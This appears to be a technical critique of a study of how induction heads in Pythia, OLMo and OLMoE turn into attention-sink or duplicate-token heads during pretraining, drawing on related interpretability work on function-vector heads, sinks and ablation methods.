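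Their main experiment shows that a head can be useful even if its attention hardly changes from one text to another. Halfway through pretraining, they found the quarter of heads whose attention varied least and fixed each one's attention at its average pattern. The heads still read value vectors from the current text. In a model with 124 million parameters, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.77%. Removing the heads completely led to higher perplexity than fixing their attention, after the same number of training tokens. Most of these heads spread their attention widely, unlike typical sink heads, but a sink head can also have nearly constant attention and still be useful. L10·H2 still places nearly a third of its attention on tokens other than the first, and what it writes from them could matter for something other than induction.

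Xu doesn't report how large the former induction heads' outputs are. A simple first test would be to measure them when the heads form and again at the end of pretraining, on both random and ordinary text. If the outputs stayed large, the heads would probably have acquired another function. If the outputs were small on random text but large on ordinary text, the heads would be dormant.

### Can a sink head recover?

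Retirement might be difficult to reverse, because softmax makes the change in a token's score proportional to its attention weight, as the equation for $\dot a_i$ shows. L10·H2's attention to B fell from about 19% to about 2%, so the same benefit from attending to B would now raise B's score only about an eighth as fast. This would be less of a problem for a head that is merely dormant, because it would still attend to useful tokens on some texts and could learn from them.

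Experiments on BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models, provide some evidence about recovery. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) classed a head as collapsed if it gave more than half of its attention to the first token. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 139 of the 384 heads were collapsed, most of them among the last seven of the 16 heads in each layer.

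This pattern probably comes from ALiBi, BLOOM's method of representing position, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Each head has its own penalty per token of distance:

$$m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/16}$$

The formula gives the later heads the gentlest penalties, although Schallon writes that they have the steepest. For a token 500 positions back, the penalty is about 354 for head 0 and 2 for head 15, so head 0 can hardly attend to the first token of a long text. The heads that became sinks are therefore mostly those that could attend to it.

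Schallon first trained the collapsed heads for 15 passes through the training text without resetting them, and none recovered. Schallon then gave them new random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero so that they wouldn't disrupt the model, and trained only these heads. All 108 heads in the first group recovered within three passes. After a second round on the remaining heads, 379 of the 384 counted as healthy.

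The first result agrees with Xu's finding that sink heads almost never stop being sinks. But further training with a low learning rate on a small amount of text is very different from pretraining, so the failure doesn't show that a sink head could never recover without a reset.

The recoveries are also less impressive than they look. A head counted as healthy if it gave at most half of its attention to the first token, whether or not it did anything useful. The repaired model was worse at predicting 12 varied test prompts, with perplexity rising from 21.5 to 28.8. A version trained on C4, a collection of web text, improved on other C4 passages, with perplexity falling from 32.4 to 29.3, but the extra training on C4 alone could explain this.

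The heads may have had too little time to become sinks again. Three passes over the C4 training text, which contained about 541,000 tokens, amount to roughly 1.6 million tokens. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks took at least a billion tokens to emerge. Schallon also reset 14 healthy heads that had given 17–48% of their attention to the first token. Those with reported results ended at 2–6%, which suggests that heads commonly give the first token little attention after a reset, whatever their earlier state.

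If recovery depends on how much attention a head still gives to useful tokens, some of Xu's former induction heads may recover more easily than others. L5·H7 still gives B roughly a tenth of its attention and could probably strengthen again without a reset. L10·H2 would have to regain much more of its attention to B. Continuing to train the final Pythia and OLMoE models on text with many repeated passages would test this, especially if the current induction heads were disabled so that copying by the former ones became useful again.

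## What happens to induction heads that become duplicate-token heads?

Two of OLMoE's early induction heads, L7·H15 and L6·H1, lost their induction pattern and became duplicate-token heads rather than sink heads. In a sequence A B … A, they now attend from the second A to the first A instead of to B. Removing L6·H1 at the end of training still eliminates about two-thirds of the model's correct answers on the induction test, while removing L10·H2, which became a sink head, has almost no effect.

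Xu concludes that induction heads that become duplicate-token heads still matter because they take on a different role in the induction circuit, unlike heads that become sinks, which leave the circuit. The table shows results for the final OLMoE model, which gets 96 of the 2,000 test sequences right when intact.

| Heads removed | Duplicate-token selectivity | Change in accuracy | Correct answers left | z-score |
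|---|---|---|---|---|
| L6·H1 | 226× | −3.1 points | 34 | −5.5 |
| L3·H15 | 181× | −3.2 points | 32 | −5.6 |
| L10·H2 | Not reported | −0.3 points | 90 | −1.1 |
| L7·H15, L6·H1 and L10·H2 | 150× for L7·H15 | −4.0 points | 16 | Below zero |

L3·H15 was never an induction head. It attended to the earlier copy of the current token at every checkpoint, and its induction selectivity never rose above 1×. Removing random heads from the same layer instead of L3·H15 lowered the score by 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Xu used only four to eight random controls per test, so the z-scores are rough. Layer 3 has just 15 other heads, and removing each in turn would show whether L3·H15 stands out.

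The evidence for L7·H15 is weaker. Xu describes both former induction heads as still contributing, but removed L7·H15 only together with the other two heads. Removing all three leaves 18 fewer correct answers than removing L6·H1 alone, and L10·H2 might account for about six of those. L7·H15 probably contributes to induction, but much less than L6·H1, unless other heads compensate when it is removed. The evidence that the two outcomes differ therefore comes mainly from one head of each kind. Those two heads also differed from the start, since L6·H1 scored 156× for induction when it formed and L10·H2 only 59×.

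### The argument that the heads stayed in the circuit

To predict B, a model has to find the earlier A and then copy the token that followed it. Xu treats these as separate steps carried out by different heads. On this account, L6·H1 used to do the copying and now finds the earlier A. Xu takes L3·H15 as confirmation, because it only ever detected duplicates and the model still depends on it.

Xu also concludes that screening heads for attention to B misses some that induction depends on. If the ablation result for L3·H15 is sound, this conclusion holds whatever that head does. It also applies to previous-token heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed the eight strongest previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, and accuracy on the induction test fell from 4.05% to zero, even though none of those heads belongs to the induction circuit.

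The same paper calls the 50× threshold "exactly right" for OLMoE because removing the four heads above it leaves no correct answers. But this result shows only that the model needs at least some of those four heads, not how many other heads it also needs.

### Does induction need a duplicate-token head?

The standard route to induction relies on a previous-token head, so removing a duplicate-token head would not break it. Xu cites Olsson and colleagues for the claim that duplicate detection is a step of induction, but that is true only of the second route they describe, in which a duplicate-token head passes on the position of the first A and a later head attends to the next position. So Xu's argument holds only if OLMoE uses the second route or something like it.

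Li and colleagues write that earlier work found each route in two-layer models without MLPs. The standard route seems to be more common, though. In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads in such models found their targets mainly through information that previous-token heads had stored.

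The second route also fits OLMoE less well than GPT-2, because OLMoE's rotary encoding provides no ready-made position for a duplicate-token head to copy. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* gives a construction that recovers positions with one transformer block and three extra dimensions in the word embeddings. OLMoE has three complete layers before L3·H15, but it is unknown whether the model has learned a similar mechanism.

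The causal mask limits what a duplicate-token head can contribute. It prevents the vector at the first A from including information from B, which comes later. A head that reads from the first A therefore can't copy B, and copying A's identity would add little because the second A already has it. The head would have to write something else, such as the position of the first A, the tokens that came before it, or the fact that A has occurred before. This could raise B's score only through later heads or MLPs, although the head could also help B by lowering the scores of competing tokens.

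### Could the duplicate-token heads feed the final induction heads?

Heads can read only what earlier layers have written, which restricts the possible connections.

| Duplicate-token head | Final induction heads it could feed |
|---|---|
| L3·H15 | L5·H10, L7·H0, L9·H8, L12·H14 |
| L6·H1 | L7·H0, L9·H8, L12·H14 |
| L7·H15 | L9·H8, L12·H14 |

L7·H15 can't feed L7·H0 because heads in the same layer run in parallel. The token position also fits, since the duplicate-token heads write at the second A, where the induction heads form their queries. The layer order permits the second route but is weak evidence for it, because any head in layers 0 to 4 could also feed all four induction heads. Xu doesn't report tracing the path from any duplicate-token head to an induction head.

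One of Xu's other experiments suggests that a second route couldn't produce the correct answers alone. That route doesn't use previous-token heads, so it should still work without them. But when Xu removed eight previous-token heads from OLMoE in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, only six of the 96 correct answers remained. Some of the removed heads also belong to the four-head induction circuit, however, so part of the drop could come from losing the heads that copy B. The random controls are also doubtful, because for each of the three models the paper lists exactly the same control accuracies as in its test of the induction circuits, even though the heads removed are different.

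OLMoE could still combine the two routes within the same induction heads. Attention scores are sums, so a match found through previous-token heads and a pointer from a duplicate-token head could both raise B's score. If they add $s_{\text{prev}}$ and $s_{\text{dup}}$ to it, and an ordinary token gets neither, then the ratio of their attention weights is

$$\frac{A_B}{A_{\text{other}}} = e^{\,s_{\text{prev}} + s_{\text{dup}}}$$

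With invented values of 3 and 2, B receives about 148 times as much attention as an ordinary token. The ratio falls to about 20 without the pointer and about 7 without the previous-token match. In this example, losing either one would put the head far below the 50× threshold, which would explain why both kinds of head seem necessary.

Xu could check this with the existing screen by removing L3·H15 and measuring how much the four final induction heads still attend to B. A sharp fall in their attention to B would mean that L3·H15 helps them find it. If their attention stayed the same, the drop in accuracy would have to have another cause.

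### Duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small

The best evidence that duplicate-token heads pass on positions comes from the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues traced the connections between its heads using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on one sentence, but replaced the output that a chosen head sent directly to certain later heads with its output on a sentence with other names. They then recomputed the rest of the model and measured how much its preference for "Mary" over "John" fell.

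They worked backwards from the prediction and first found the heads that copy a name into it. They then found four heads, which they call S-Inhibition heads, that steer the name-copying heads away from "John". Four more heads affected what the S-Inhibition heads read at the second "John". Two of these, the duplicate-token heads, attended to the first "John". The other two attended to the token after the first "John" and behaved as induction heads on repeated random text.

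Wang and colleagues then tested what information these four heads were sending. Altering only the position information lowered the model's preference for "Mary" at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the repeated name while keeping its positions had less than 8% of that effect. The signal therefore mostly indicates where the first "John" is. They say they didn't check whether the duplicate-token heads' weights actually copy GPT-2's position vectors.

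The model's mistakes also fit this account. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when "Mary" also occurred a second time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" in the same place had no such effect.

In this circuit, duplicate-token heads send a pointer to heads that suppress a name. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes one such connection, from duplicate-token head 3.0 (layer 3) to S-Inhibition head 7.9 (layer 7). The circuit is a good precedent for a duplicate-token head that sends a pointer, but Xu's argument depends on the pointer going to induction heads.

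Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to that. They describe GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads as feeding both its induction heads and its S-Inhibition heads, but their experiment wasn't designed to measure how much the induction heads depend on this input. They isolated the circuit by replacing all other connections with average values, then gave it sentences in which both names were repeated. The table shows how far the correct name's score exceeded the wrong one's.

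| Sentence | Whole model | Isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The isolated circuit did better than the whole model on the harder sentences because Nainani and colleagues had cut the paths to the duplicate-token heads from every word except the second "John", so those heads could flag only the wrong name. Ablation in OLMoE could mislead in a similar way, because what a model does without a head can differ from what the head contributes in the intact model.

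The GPT-2 circuit also suggests that L6·H1 may have signalled a repeat from the beginning and changed only which token it attended to. In that circuit, induction heads and duplicate-token heads serve the same function, since both signal the position of the first "John" to the S-Inhibition heads. A head could therefore shift its attention from the token after "John" to "John" itself and keep sending the same signal. At formation, Xu removed L6·H1 only together with L7·H15 and L10·H2. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points, so the group mattered, but this doesn't show whether L6·H1 was copying B or signalling a repeat. Measuring how much its output directly raised B's score, at formation and at the end, would show whether its function changed or only the token it attended to.

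### Other explanations for the loss of accuracy

OLMoE could use the fact that A is repeated without using the position of the first A. Later layers might rely more on copying when they receive a signal that a token has occurred before. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) shows that models can use such a signal in opposite ways. Later heads use it to determine which name to ignore in the sentence about Mary and John, and which token to copy in a task about the colours of objects. If L3·H15 sends a general signal of this kind, it helps induction but isn't the step that finds the earlier A.

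The head might also lower the scores of other likely tokens. Xu counts an answer as correct only when B has the highest score, so a head that did this would look just as important as one that raised B's score. Reporting B's score separately from those of the closest competing tokens would distinguish the two cases.

The duplicate-token label also doesn't establish that this attention pattern is what matters. By the formula inferred earlier, L6·H1 gives at most 47% of its attention to the first A, and what it writes from other tokens could be the useful part. Xu's companion paper on more complex tasks has an example of a misleading attention pattern. Five heads in Pythia 1B attend to the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, as name-copying heads should, but removing them raised accuracy by 7 points.

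Finally, zeroing a head may disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with repetition. Wang and colleagues switched to mean ablation partly because zeroing gave them noisy results. Xu's random controls make it unlikely that zeroing an arbitrary layer 3 head would do this much damage, but they don't rule out that L3·H15 has an unusually large output and that removing it would disrupt many predictions.

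OLMoE's few correct answers do seem easy to disrupt. Removing L6·H1 loses 62 of the 96, and removing L3·H15 loses 64, so at least 30 must depend on both heads. We would expect this if the two heads do different parts of one computation, but also if B usually ranks first by a narrow margin, so that any sizeable change to the residual stream puts another token first. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing one random set of four heads lowered OLMoE's score by 3.5 points, more than removing either duplicate-token head does, although that draw was probably unlucky.

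Repeating the ablations by replacing outputs with their averages, on random text and on ordinary text without repeats, would help distinguish a general disturbance from a loss of induction. If L3·H15's output mattered only where a token recurs, that would greatly strengthen the case that the head has some role in handling repeats. Showing that the head belongs to the induction circuit in Xu's sense would still require path patching from L3·H15 to the queries of the four final induction heads.

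## What other roles can a former induction head take?

All six former induction heads that Xu examines end training with a sink or duplicate-token label. But the screen has only six labels, and Xu notes that the list isn't exhaustive. For example, no label covers heads that take part in multi-step tasks such as completing the sentence about Mary and John. The labels also describe attention at one position in random text, so a head that looks like a sink there could do something else on ordinary text.

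Research on other models suggests that a former induction head could summarise a task that the prompt demonstrates, copy only after a longer match, or attend to tokens that it has learned to associate with the current one.

### Function-vector heads

A language model can often work out a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot learning. For example, if the prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with "big", the model may answer "small". Some heads, called function-vector heads, write a vector that summarises the task. Adding this function vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

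In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores.

The induction score is measured on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. It is the average share of attention that a head gives, during the second copy, to the token that should come next.

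For the function-vector score, they used prompts with ten worked examples of a task. They first calculated the head's average output $\bar a^t$ on normal prompts for task $t$. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with $\bar a^t$:

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

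Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. A high score means that the head's average output carries enough information about the task to make the correct answer more likely. The score depends on the head's output, whereas Xu's labels depend only on where the head attends.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

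### Which heads does few-shot learning need?

Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing function-vector heads this way lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but some of the induction heads also had high function-vector scores.

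To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, a second test removed heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

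The result was different for Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. A head that switches from induction to function vectors could therefore become less useful for predicting long texts and more useful for few-shot tasks.

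In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) report a result that seems to conflict with this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten examples and asked it to classify short sequences by whether they followed a pattern, such as the repetition in "XHXH". When they removed three or more of the strongest induction heads, the share of patterned letter sequences that the model recognised fell by 75 to 77 percentage points.

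However, they didn't spare function-vector heads, so some of the heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads. It is also unclear how they selected heads. One sentence in their method describes attention to the token that should come next, but another describes attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which would select duplicate-token heads. Removing three heads also made the model better at recognising letter sequences without a pattern, so part of the drop may have occurred because the model began to favour one of the two answers.

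### From induction to function vectors

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept rising until the end of training.

Many of the heads that ended training as function-vector heads started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the opposite change. The heads that ended training as strong induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

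Timing explains part of this asymmetry, because function-vector heads did not exist yet when induction heads formed. A head could still have switched from function vectors to induction later in training, but none of the strongest heads did. Some models have few heads in the top 2%, with only two or three in Pythia 1B compared with about 20 in each of the two largest Pythia models.

The induction score is a share of a head's attention, so it falls whenever the head attends more to anything else, including the first token. Sinks were spreading through Pythia 1B at about the same time. Some heads may therefore have become both function-vector heads and sink heads, attending to the first token when the text demonstrates no task.

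Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the change. The first is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, so heads learn the simpler behaviour first and lose it when the more complex one proves more useful. This fits the order of events, but it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

The second explanation is that these heads do both jobs, and perhaps others. Their induction scores would fall because their attention is divided among more uses. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads that lack significant induction scores still harms few-shot learning.

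That argument is weaker than it seems, because the ablation spared only the top 2% of induction heads. A function-vector head at the 90th percentile for induction could still be among those removed, and it might still do some induction. Removing heads at the end of training also can't show whether function-vector heads needed an induction stage to develop. As a better test, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

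### Induction that needs a longer match

A head can also remain an induction head but become more selective about when it copies. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that two seemingly redundant induction heads in GPT-2 small, heads 1 and 5 in layer 5, respond to different amounts of repetition.

The first clue came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's output into a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one concept. Some of the directions most closely tied to head 1 became active only when at least two consecutive tokens matched earlier text, as in "A B C … A B", where C should come next.

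Kissane and colleagues confirmed the difference without the autoencoder. On random tokens, head 1 gave less than 30% of its attention to the token that should come next when only one token matched, but more than 70% when the match was longer. Head 5 already gave about 70% after a single matching token. The researchers also replaced one token in longer repeats from real text, so that only one token still matched. Head 1's attention to the token that should come next fell from 55% to 5%, while head 5's remained at 43%.

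This result comes from a fully trained model, so it doesn't show that heads become stricter during training. But they plausibly might, because many different words can follow a common word such as "the", so a match of two tokens is a better guide to what comes next than a match of one.

Stricter matching probably doesn't explain the falling induction scores in Yin and Steinhardt's study. In the second copy of their 50-token sequence, every position after the first has at least two matching tokens, so a head that began to require two would keep nearly all of its score. On Xu's test, where only A matches, the same head could lose its entire score.

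Kissane and colleagues also examined the ten directions most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Only 14 heads seemed to have a single role, which suggests that about 90% have at least two. The team made these judgements by hand but checked one case by ablation. Head 2 of layer 10 mattered more than any other head in its layer both for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. If heads in Xu's models are similar, a former induction head may have had another role all along and lost only its induction role.

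### When copying from context fades

Small transformers can also replace copying from context with a different strategy. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer models to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead.

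The test for copying used sequences in which each character's label was randomly set to 0 or 1, so memorised labels were useless. Accuracy rose well above chance and later declined, even though the training loss kept falling. The same thing happened when token embeddings from Llama models replaced the images.

Making the models wider slowed the decline in copying, as did adding more characters or making some characters moderately more common than others. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent the decline over the training lengths tested. Making the models deeper did not preserve copying.

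*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) investigated the mechanism in a smaller model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each sequence now had two labelled images of characters and a third to label. The model's final strategy was a hybrid. It had memorised each character's label, but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence.

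At first, previous-token heads in layer 1 and induction heads in layer 2 copied the label that followed the matching image. Later, the layer 1 heads attended from each token to itself. The layer 2 heads then attended to and copied the label they associated with the final image, even if that label followed a different image in the sequence. A similar head in a language model might attend from "New" to an earlier "York", whatever word came before "York".

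The layer 2 heads changed their behaviour with little change to their weights. Giving earlier checkpoints the final layer 2 weights barely changed the model's behaviour at any checkpoint after the induction heads had formed. Holding the layer 1 weights fixed, by contrast, stopped further changes in behaviour. An induction head can therefore lose its pattern because the heads that feed it have changed.

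This might have happened to some of OLMoE's induction heads, since some of its previous-token heads also dropped out during training. But other induction heads grew stronger over the same period, so the model can't have lost all of its previous-token signal. If so, the induction heads that declined must have depended on different previous-token heads than the induction heads that grew stronger.

The two strategies competed for layer 1 but shared layer 2, a combination the 2025 paper calls "coopetition". When labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only copying could work, training stalled for a long time. Copying was much easier to learn when training started with the layer 2 weights of a model that had settled on the hybrid strategy. This result supports the general idea behind Yin and Steinhardt's first explanation, that heads developed for one strategy can help a model learn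 another. In this experiment, though, the lasting strategy helped the temporary one form.

Neither study trained a language model, and there are good reasons to doubt that copying would fade in the same way in one. In the 2025 experiments, copying lasted when the matching image was identical to the final image rather than a different drawing of the same character. Repeated tokens in text are always identical. Text also contains new names and phrases that a model can't have memorised, so copying remains useful. In Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models, few-shot accuracy kept rising throughout training. The small models in the two studies are better evidence for how an individual head might change than for the loss of in-context learning as a whole.

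### What these roles would look like under Xu's screen

None of these studies used Xu's screen, so the table gives the most likely results based on how each kind of head behaves elsewhere.

| New role | Likely result at the second A | Text on which removing the head should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector head | Sink label or no label, because the text demonstrates no task | Prompts with worked examples |
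| Long-match induction head | Weaker induction score, often with a sink label | Text with repeated phrases |
| Head that follows learned associations | Sink label or no label, because A and B are a random pair | Text in which familiar combinations recur |

A long-match head could still pass the screen. GPT-2 small's head 1 gives just under 30% of its attention to the next token after a one-token match in random text. Its selectivity there is about 75× under the formula printed in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and about 100× under the inferred one, both above the 50× threshold. Its 5% share on altered real text would give only about 13× under either formula. These scores would all be higher if Xu's baseline excludes the first token. Stricter matching could therefore explain a partial decline like L10·H2's more easily than a near-total one like L6·H1's.

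Any of these roles could explain why removing Pythia 1B's three former induction heads barely affects Xu's test, because the test has no worked examples, no matches longer than one token and no familiar pairs. Calculating function-vector scores for those three heads would be a good first step, because Pythia 1B and 1.4B had markedly higher maximum scores than the other models Yin and Steinhardt studied. The scores can't simply be looked up by head number in Yin and Steinhardt's results, because they used Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, and Xu doesn't mention using that version.

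## Do these outcomes depend on architecture, data or scale?

All three of Pythia 1B's former induction heads became sink heads, while two of OLMoE's three became duplicate-token heads. OLMo's only early induction head stayed in the circuit. Xu concludes that whether a head still matters depends on what it turns into, not on the model's architecture.

The best support for this comes from a single model, OLMoE, where removing the duplicate-token head L6·H1 does far more damage than removing the sink head L10·H2. Differences between models therefore can't explain the contrast, but architecture or data could still influence which kind of head a declining induction head becomes.

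Three models with one training run each are too few to show whether these outcomes depend on architecture, data or scale. Both duplicate-token heads were in OLMoE, which would happen one time in five if chance alone had picked two of the six heads. Heads in the same run also affect one another, so the six amount to fewer than six independent observations. Xu acknowledges this limit and says the duplicate-token outcome could come from the mixture-of-experts design, the data, the scale or a quirk of the run. Xu draws firmer conclusions about attention sinks, but these rest partly on a mistake about the training data.

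### OLMo and OLMoE learned from different text

Xu treats the three models as two controlled comparisons. Pythia and OLMo are both dense, so a difference between them should come from the data. OLMo and OLMoE supposedly share the DCLM corpus, so a difference between them should come from the architecture.

According to the *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024*, the model trained mainly on version 1.7 of Dolma, the Allen Institute for AI's own collection, rather than on DCLM. In a final phase, it trained on a higher-quality subset while the learning rate fell to zero.

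Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) report in *OLMoE* that 95% of the model's training text, or 3,860 billion of 4,060 billion tokens, is filtered web pages from DCLM. The rest is code, scientific papers, mathematics and Wikipedia, some of it from Dolma 1.7. They state that OLMoE differs from the OLMo models in architecture, several training settings and data.

They also removed every document in which a short phrase repeated 32 or more times in a row. This could affect induction heads, because copying helps a model predict such repeated text. AI2 mentions deduplication and quality filtering for Dolma 1.7, but the card lacks the details needed to tell whether OLMo's data had a similar filter.

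The models differ in other ways too:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training text | The Pile | Dolma 1.7 | DCLM |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 1.1 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Heads in each of 16 layers | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| MLPs | Dense | Dense | 64 experts per layer, 8 used per token |

In OLMo, 16 heads share a vector of 2,048 dimensions, so each head has 128 dimensions. Pythia has a similar number of parameters and the same number of layers but half as many heads, so its heads should be about twice as large.

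The models also differ in normalisation, which rescales vectors before they enter a layer. OLMoE normalises queries and keys as well, which limits the size of attention scores. AI2 says the 7-billion-parameter OLMo uses layer normalisation without learned weights, and the smaller version probably does the same.

OLMo also runs each MLP after the attention layer, while Pythia's GPT-NeoX design runs the two in parallel on the same input. Pythia's first MLP therefore can't amplify what the first attention layer writes about the first token. This may partly explain why Pythia's sinks start deeper in the network than OLMo's.

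### Which of Xu's claims survive?

Xu credits OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design with making sinks spread more gradually than in OLMo and with lowering their final share. The comparison can't support either claim, because the two models also differ in data, normalisation and training length. Xu also puts the reduction in final share at about 10 percentage points, but the shares are 80.9% in OLMo and 75.8% in OLMoE, a difference of about 5.

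Comparing OLMo with Pythia also doesn't show that DCLM produces a sharper rise and a higher final share than the Pile. OLMo's main corpus was not DCLM. OLMo also trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia and had more heads, which were probably smaller.

Even the ranking of the models depends on when we compare them. OLMoE ended training with a larger share of sink heads than Pythia. But at 300 billion tokens, when Pythia's training ended, OLMoE's share was probably smaller than Pythia's, while OLMo's was already larger. Comparing the models at the same token count isn't clean either, because 300 billion tokens was the end of Pythia's learning-rate schedule but an early point in OLMoE's.

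Xu writes that the time when the first sinks appear varies with both data and architecture, and that the study doesn't separate their effects. The same caution applies to the shape of the curves, the final shares, and the finding that previous-token and self heads turn over most in OLMoE, the only mixture-of-experts model in the study.

Xu's measurements within each model don't depend on the corpus labels, so the correction doesn't affect the turnover in Pythia and OLMoE or the contrast between L6·H1 and L10·H2. The three models still acquired sinks at different rates, but Xu's explanation for the difference no longer holds.

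### Head size and sinks

Controlled experiments give better evidence about architecture. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with about 7 billion parameters on DCLM, usually for 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the setup at a time. They measured the share of heads with a sink using Gu and colleagues' metric.

Head size varied within each of two series of models. In one series, every layer had 32 heads, so smaller heads meant less attention capacity overall. In the other, models with smaller heads had more of them, which kept the total capacity fixed.

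| Dimensions per head | Sink share with 32 heads per layer | Sink share with total capacity fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% (512 heads) |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% (256 heads) |
| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% (128 heads) |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% (64 heads) |
| 128 | 46.0% | 46.0% (32 heads) |
| 256 | Not tested | 52.1% (16 heads) |

The number of heads mattered less. With 128 dimensions per head, going from 8 to 32 heads per layer raised the share from 37.1% to 46.0%.

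Sun and colleagues explain the effect of head size geometrically. Normalisation leaves little of the first token's vector except the few very large values that early layers gave it, so its key lies in only one or two dimensions of the head's space. For the head to use the first token as a sink, its queries must match this key much better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens. A larger head has more dimensions in which to separate this key from the others.

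Models with small heads also predicted text less well, so some of the effect may come from poorer training in general. But in the fixed-capacity series, perplexity fell only from 10.7 to 10.1 while the sink share rose nearly fivefold.

Head size alone doesn't explain the difference between Pythia and OLMo. In these experiments, doubling head size from 128 to 256 dimensions at fixed capacity added 6 points, so we would expect more sinks in Pythia. OLMo instead had about 12 points more than Pythia at a similar number of tokens. The two studies measure sinks differently, but a difference in the opposite direction suggests that something else mattered more.

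There are many candidates, because ordinary training choices also changed the sink share:

| Change to the baseline model | Sink share |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Twice as many training tokens | 63.3% |
| No decay of the learning rate | 56.8% |
| No weight decay | 33.8% |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 18.6% |
| MLPs with a simpler activation function (GELU) | 69.3% |
| No training loss on positions before 2,048 | 1.2% |

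Most of these effects are several times larger than the 5-point gap between OLMo and OLMoE, so small differences in the training recipe could produce that gap even if the mixture-of-experts design had no effect.

The last row also shows that the data's structure matters. Sun and colleagues argue that sinks help a model ignore distant text when it predicts from nearby words, so they become less useful when the training loss counts only predictions made with a long context. The maximum context length mattered much less. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, with the loss counted at every position, left the share at about 46%. Pythia's shorter context (2,048 tokens, versus 4,096 for OLMo) is therefore unlikely to explain much.

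These experiments hold the data fixed, so they show that architecture and training settings influence sinks. They don't track induction heads, so they don't show whether more induction heads become sinks in models that have more sinks.

### Changing the data during training

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes a test meant to change only the data. A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters trained for 17,600 steps on FineWeb, a filtered web collection, and then for another 8,000 on OpenWebText. The same five heads passed the 50× induction screen at the end of each phase, and the number of sink heads was 29 of 144 (20.1%) both times.

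The result shows that induction heads can survive a change of corpus, but the test was mild. Both collections are English web text, and the model was already well trained before the switch. Xu says the second phase lasted roughly 0.5 billion tokens. If the first phase covered FineWeb's 10-billion-token sample once, and the steps in both phases were the same size, the second phase's 8,000 steps would come to about 4.5 billion. Both figures are small compared with the 80 billion tokens Pythia 1B had trained on when its complete final circuit was first present.

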